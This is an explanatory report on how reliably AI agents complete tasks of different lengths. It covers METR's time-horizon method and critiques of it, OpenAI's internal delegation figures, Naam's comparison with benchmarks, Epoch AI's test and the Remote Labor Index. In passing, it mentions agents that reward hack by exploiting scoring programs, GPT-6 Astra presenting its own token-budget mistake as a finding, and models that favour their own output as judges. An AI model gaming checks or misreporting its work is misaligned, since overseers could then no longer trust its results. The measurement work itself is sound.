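A company could let an agent act alone when its stated confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. This works only if the agent's confidence is lower on the cases it is likely to get wrong. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence predicted their errors no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave modestly useful confidence ratings. For now, a company that wants to divide the work safely has to decide for itself which requests the agent may handle, using repeated trials on requests of the same kind.

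## METR's time horizons and how success falls as tasks get longer

Requests of the same kind can differ in length, and agents fail more often at longer ones. A τ-bench booking would take a person a few minutes, while Regehr thought many programmers couldn't write a compiler like Anthropic's in six months. Forecasters therefore can't tell much about success on long tasks from the success rate on short ones unless they know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

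The best-known evidence on how success falls as tasks get longer comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR reports an agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The set METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

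METR then pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

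Many of the task lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's judgment instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. According to METR, people's actual times are available for only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR next chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a small practice set, so that faults in the set-up don't count against the model. Each agent then attempts every task in six independent runs, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the scores.

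Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success p is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, which means that every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the other figure METR reports:

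80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

### Task length is not working time

METR explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. Many readers mistakenly take a two-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

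For the same reason, the fact that an agent ran for a long time isn't evidence that it has a long time horizon. Cursor's agents worked on their browser for close to a week, and Devin once spent more than a day on an impossible deployment. A video of an agent working through the night shows that its scaffold can keep it running, but not that the agent can do a night's worth of difficult work.

A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among many people or agents. Parts of Anthropic's compiler project could be split this way too, since each agent could fix a different failing test.

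The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's job. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

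### The record from March 2025 to November 2026

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and expanded its set of tasks in early 2026. The table gives some of its 50% horizons from before and after the change.

| Model | Release | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
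| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | About 12 hours |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes changes like this mainly to the change in tasks and to chance variation between runs. The new estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about two to eight hours.

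The growth over time is much larger than these uncertainties. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2023, METR estimated the doubling time at 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the enlarged set.

By the spring of 2026, METR's test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

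*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, is METR's next major update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

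Faisal doesn't say what success rate the work-week figure is based on. An agent that finishes half of all week-long tasks is much less useful than one that finishes 80% of them, so a forecaster should find out which rate it refers to before using the figure.

The agents did worse at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train agents by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result quickly. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, so there is little fast feedback to train on. Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaders of the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by these weaknesses.

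Time horizons measured on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR-style 80% horizons are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have found in their own work.

### How failures add up over a long task

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of success then halves whenever the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life:

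p = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 64% of two-hour tasks, 41% of four-hour tasks and 17% of eight-hour tasks.

Solving the formula for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p), the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate p. The table applies this to GPT-5, using its original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for h. The last column uses the type of curve METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's measured 50% and 80% horizons.

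| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon, half-life model | GPT-5, half-life model | GPT-5, METR's type of curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 0.32 | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and nobody has checked them against enough tasks. But on both curves, a company that needs 99% success can't rely on GPT-5 for tasks anywhere near its headline figure of two hours.

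Dividing a long task into pieces doesn't help by itself. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and faces an eight-hour task. Under the half-life model, it has a 6% chance of success. If the task is split into four two-hour pieces, the agent has a 50% chance on each, so its chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, which is still 6%. If a perfect checker tests each piece and the agent gets up to four attempts at each, the chance rises to 77%.

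Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, was able to write a compiler that would take a person many months, partly because Carlini's tests let the agents find and repair mistakes along the way. A model can finish a large project with such tests even if its horizon is much shorter, so the length of the project is not a measure of the horizon.

The half-life model offers a clear explanation of why agents fail, unlike METR's logistic curve, which is just a convenient shape. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two approaches on problems from a website that combines mathematics and programming. The two approaches ranked the AI models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. The choice of curve matters more for high success rates, as the table shows.

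### Why GPT-5 doesn't fit the half-life model

METR's report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdko, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 80% horizon is 0.18 times the 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts 0.32. The model predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 88% of 25-minute tasks, and METR's estimate is 80%.

The half-life model overestimates GPT-5's success rate on short tasks and probably underestimates it on long ones. For an eight-hour task, it predicts a 9% chance of success, while METR's type of curve predicts 26%.

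The main reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If the half-life model applied equally to every task, GPT-5 would have between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on each of these tasks. All six runs would then have the same outcome on at most about 7% of the tasks, but METR found that they did on about two-thirds.

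To see how such differences change the curve, suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the harder half of its tasks and eight hours on the easier half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 91 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, or 0.22 of that. The agent fails many of the harder tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon. It still completes many of the easier ones when they are long, so its success rate falls more slowly at longer task lengths.

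Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern beyond GPT-5, in METR's results for 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either always succeeded or always failed. That share should have been about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and task length.

On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, an owner or demo maker can therefore use repeated trials to find the one-third of tasks that the model completes dependably. Someone with a new task of that length still has only about an even chance of success.

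If GPT-6 Astra's work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. This is a rough guess, partly because 80% horizons are much less certain than 50% ones.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many customers would care most about the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating it would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on faults in the tasks. If one short task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

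METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable first guess, but the 80% horizon provides less independent support than it seems to, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the curve has only two parameters, h and β, so it can't fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve may become flatter, and its 80% horizon can then fall even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. Kwa described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought that METR had added as a check. He would prefer a more flexible curve that only has to fall as tasks get longer.

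Alexander Barry found an example of the same problem in a March 2026 analysis for METR. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine. It fell even though the results were strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

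Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Part of the gap between GPT-5's ratio and the one the half-life model predicts may therefore come from METR's choice of curve. The repeated runs are stronger evidence against the half-life model because they don't depend on any curve.

The version that best predicted results on tasks Barry had held back used the same β for every model. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. A difference between two models that appears only in their 80% horizons may therefore be noise.

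### What later analyses changed

In October 2026, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned another assumption behind METR's curve, that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct.

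A jump in the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The alternative curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures tested. They mostly change the horizons of models from the GPT-4 era and barely move those of the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model that doesn't convert task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So METR's figures seem to rank models' ability at these tasks well, even where converting that ability into hours is doubtful.

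That translation may become harder. No task in the set they studied takes a person more than 30 hours, and human time may not track difficulty in the same way for longer tasks. METR's November update goes well beyond that range, so its new horizons need the same kind of check.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human completion times METR uses to measure task length. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. If METR's times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people's times typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

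METR also leaves out people who failed a task when it calculates how long the task takes. They would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the recorded times may be too short. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry found an error that inflates the strongest models' horizons. The longest times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

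These corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all horizons equally leaves their growth rate the same. A bias that grows with task length would change that rate. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

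The choice of tasks remains a larger problem than the choice of statistics. Barry recalculated the horizons using only METR's private tasks, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's widely quoted 12-hour horizon fell to just over seven hours. The difference came almost entirely from a few public tasks that involve making a program or model perform better. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at this kind of work in general.

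The rapid growth of horizons on this kind of task up to 2026 is well established, but how it will continue is less clear. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster can use the recent doubling time for a short extrapolation, but a good fit to past data doesn't show which curve to trust for a long one.

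### Task length and repeated runs

METR's headline figures are averages, so they don't directly show whether an agent becomes less consistent as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested this with ten models with public weights. They used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds.

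| Estimated human time | Average success rate | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success generally falls faster than it would with a constant failure rate. But they calculate this as if the tasks in the third row were only four times as long as those in the first. Measured in human time, they are at least six times as long, and the tasks in the last row are at least 24 times as long. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 79.8% of the longest tasks, whereas at a constant failure rate per human minute it would have succeeded at no more than about 17%.

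These results suggest that the half-life model underestimates success on long tasks, as it seems to for GPT-5. One reason is that the time a task takes a person can be a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions, while a software task of that length takes 15 to 25. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for unfinished work. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

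The evidence on repeated runs is less complete. The researchers break down average success rates by task length, but not pass^3, and an average only narrows pass^3 to a range. Over all three runs, DeepSeek V3 succeeded in about 93% of trials on the shortest tasks and 82% on the longest. It must therefore have completed between 79% and 93% of the shortest tasks all three times, and between 46% and 82% of the longest. Its pass^3 could have fallen a lot or hardly at all as tasks got longer.

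Khanal and colleagues also measured how much success rates varied between tasks. For DeepSeek V3, this variance was about 2.5 times as high on tasks of more than 30 minutes as on shorter ones. They interpret the increase as greater unpredictability from run to run. But when an average success rate falls from 93% to 83%, tasks have more room to differ, and the largest possible variance more than doubles. So the lower success rate can account for most of the increase, even if the agent repeats its results just as consistently.

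The researchers tried to help agents with long tasks by adding a notepad where an agent could save important observations and reread them at every step. The notepad lowered the partial-credit scores of six of the ten models on tasks longer than 30 minutes and made little difference to the other four. Writing and rereading notes used up steps and space that the agents needed for the task.

An early trial of the benchmark also accidentally overstated three models' success rates by up to 15%. The models ran on free accounts and reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones. The researchers switched to paid access for the main study.

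A ranking based on short tasks can be misleading even without such accidents. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but the fourth highest on the longest (66.7%). Its lead on the shortest tasks was well within the margin of error. On the longest tasks, it was at least 13 points behind each of the top three models, and that difference is probably real. A buyer who tested only five-minute jobs would have missed it.

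## Delegated work inside AI companies

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Requests people send to agents at work are often vaguer, and nobody has timed a person doing them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well agents handle the work their staff give them.

### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

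This definition is easier to meet than it sounds. An agent that "can" do three-day tasks may still fail at most of them, and "under human direction" allows a researcher to step in when the agent goes wrong. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's announcement may well be true as worded, but it doesn't mean that a researcher can hand over three days of work and expect it back finished.

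OpenAI also reported that its researchers were posting less in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team had stopped holding them. This is fairly good evidence that agents had become useful for fixing technical problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of success. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

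### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI judged whether agents had succeeded by using an "agentic classifier", its term for an AI agent that sorts cases into categories. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could determine.

Each of these choices can shift the result. If agents succeed at 40% of tasks, and the classifier accepts 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the measured success rate would be 44%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also inflates the measured rate, since outcomes are hardest to establish in open-ended work, where agents tend to be weaker. Errors in the estimated human times put some short tasks in the long group and some long tasks in the short group, so success appears to depend less on length than it does.

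OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison. The new rates therefore can't be combined directly with the September figure on interventions.

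Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the inference and serving tasks as complex coding tasks. A manager who knew only the 46% average for tasks of two to four hours would trust agents too little with monitoring and too much with inference and serving code.

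The 79% also needs careful interpretation, because if most training runs have no serious problems, an agent that always reported "no problem" would usually be right. A company that wants to leave its training runs to an agent needs to know what share of the real problems the agent catches.

Agents that succeed less than half the time can still be valuable to someone who can check their results. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, though, and in interviews researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

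### How delegation changes the success rate

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not mean that agents became twice as good. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. People also learn what agents are bad at and keep that work for themselves, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same.

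Grouping tasks by how long they take a person only partly solves this problem, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The made-up example below divides two-to-four-hour tasks into routine and unusual ones.

| | Success on routine tasks | Success on unusual tasks | Share of routine tasks | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 50% | 5% | 40% | 23% |
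| October, same agent, safer requests | 50% | 5% | 91% | 46% |
| October, much better agent, harder requests | 80% | 35% | 24% | 46% |

The published figure for October would be the same whether the agent had not improved at all or had improved enough to score 53% on the March mix of tasks.

OpenAI's data suggest that requests became harder. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. By October, according to The Rundown AI, more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, and someone with four agents can risk giving one of them a task it is unlikely to complete. The 46% therefore probably understates the agents' progress since March. This is only a guess, since neither fact shows how difficulty changed among tasks of the same length.

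Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Because this is a share of all the work, researchers can't raise it by keeping difficult tasks for themselves. But it is weak evidence of how often Claude fails, and it is based partly on ratings that Claude generated.

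A more direct solution is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Neither group could choose an easier task, so differences in which tasks people delegate can't explain the result. The pilot covers only one task, though, and it measures how much a model helps a person. That help can be large even if the model rarely finishes anything alone.

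AI companies could do something similar with their own data by saving a random sample of one month's requests and giving the same sample to every new model.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work. He added comparable data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google describes the model and its test results.

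Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. He takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and converts it into a METR-style horizon. This benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one he finds in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one he finds in Google's.

Naam estimates the best 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same internal horizons throughout, his other ratios imply the times in this table.

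| 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal data | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate for a matching model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Benchmark-based estimate for the best model on September 1 | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

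*AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI overtaking human researchers within a few years.

The ratio is four times as large when Naam compares internal work with the best model instead of a matching one. The lower ratios, 33 and 41, are fairer because they use a matching model.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on the 12-minute figure, using the type of curve METR uses. The curve is drawn through the two rates, assuming that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

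| Horizon from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his reading of the data is reasonable. But both success rates are far below 80%, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks, and small errors in those rates change it a lot. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would grow by only about five minutes.

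Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The rough calculation also shows that the 80% horizon barely grew, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, in line with METR's estimate of 131 to 165 days for its own tasks. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon. Thomas Kwa had pointed out the same effect in METR's results.

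The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, that is about 18 times the internal figure.

A time lag may be easier to use in a forecast than either ratio. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's agents had roughly the same horizons on delegated work about 14 months later, in October 2026. So a forecaster who expected agents to do as well on real research as on METR's tasks would have been a little over a year early. That is a serious error for someone planning next year's budget, but much less dramatic than a factor of 33. The error could become more serious at high success rates if the 80% horizon keeps growing slowly.

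### Three objections

One of three objections Naam records to his own argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert from, because it mixes different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model's overall score of 166 reflects 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering. Converting the overall score could therefore overstate the model's horizon on software tasks. However, the earlier rough estimate of seven hours for GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon doesn't depend on the index and is close to the 6.6 hours in Naam's comparison, so the index is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

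The ratio of 33 describes OpenAI's own work, so it would be a poor guide to the whole industry if Anthropic were far ahead of the other companies. Benchmarks give only weak support for such a lead. Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points above GPT-6 Astra in software engineering and two points below it overall.

Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't settle the question. METR assessed Anthropic in November and estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI notes that the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

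The most serious objection is that a researcher may ask for something impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or making a wrong idea work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a company's records include them. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short of 80% success and so have no 80% horizon.

The next table repeats the rough calculation for October, but assumes that some tasks in each group were impossible and measures the horizon on the rest.

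| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest | How many times longer 6.6 hours is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 15% | 3 h 31 min | 34 minutes | 12 |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 17 min | 5 |

Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap only if they made up a large share of requests, and even then a sizeable gap would remain. Checking a random sample of failed requests by hand would show how common impossible tasks are.

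Some of the remaining gap may come from how OpenAI and METR measure task length. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the same task would count as longer on METR's scale, which is based on people new to it. Random errors in OpenAI's estimated times would also flatten the curve and make its 80% horizon too short.

Naam's figures are mainly evidence against forecasts that apply benchmark horizons directly to research work. METR doesn't expect its horizons to hold for all kinds of work, and Naam credits Kinniment and colleagues with trying to make its tests more realistic. He is right that a forecast about research needs data from research. But the internal data are too rough to establish that the true ratio is 33 rather than, say, 10.

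### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Outsiders can avoid the selection effects of delegation by fixing the tasks and the standard in advance. Epoch AI did this with work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the institute judged the models by the standards it applies to employees. Each task has a rubric listing its requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

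In October, the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much information.

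*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round in which six models' work was graded by hand. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are nearly tied on Epoch's capabilities index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

An agent can average 82% on a rubric without finishing a single task. If a task has ten requirements and the agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a rubric score can be much higher than a success rate. An employee still has to find and fix the faults, which can take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

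The complete lack of passes also reflects which tasks Epoch kept in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that agents can do makes room for harder ones, but it also ensures that agents fail most of what remains. Readers who see only the latest results could miss that AI already does some of Epoch's work.

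The sample is also small, since the October test covered five kinds of work. If an agent tries one task of each kind and fails all five, its real success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

In the November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to be careful with success rates from AI judges, including those OpenAI and Anthropic use. Either company could have people grade a random sample of the same tasks and publish how often the human and AI grades agree.

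### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average. A paid professional has already completed each project.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates for AI agents. The automation rate is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's.

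| Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent at the benchmark's launch | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |

The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 21%, so the increase since launch is far too large to be chance. But the newer models also had better scaffolds, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the models.

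GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the freelance projects, compared with 79.5% of its trials on τ-bench's airline tasks. An airline booking takes a few steps with a fixed set of tools, while a freelance project can require an agent to produce a video or a building plan that a client would pay for. The freelance projects are also graded strictly, so a draft that would save a designer half a day counts as a failure if the professional's version is better.

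The low rates don't justify forecasting that freelance work will be safe for long. The best automation rate rose about sixfold in eight months, to 15.8%. The odds of success rose about sevenfold, and if they rose that much again, the rate would reach about 58%. Progress could easily be slower, since better scaffolds may have provided a one-time gain and the remaining projects are probably harder. But the results exclude newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 15.8% may already be out of date.

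## When one success is enough

A client whose agent failed at five projects out of six would probably go back to hiring people, but some work only has to succeed once. One correct proof settles a mathematical problem, however many wrong ones came before it. Discounting such a proof because the model usually fails is the opposite of the mistake made by viewers who judged an agent's success rate from its launch film.

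### The October 2026 mathematics release

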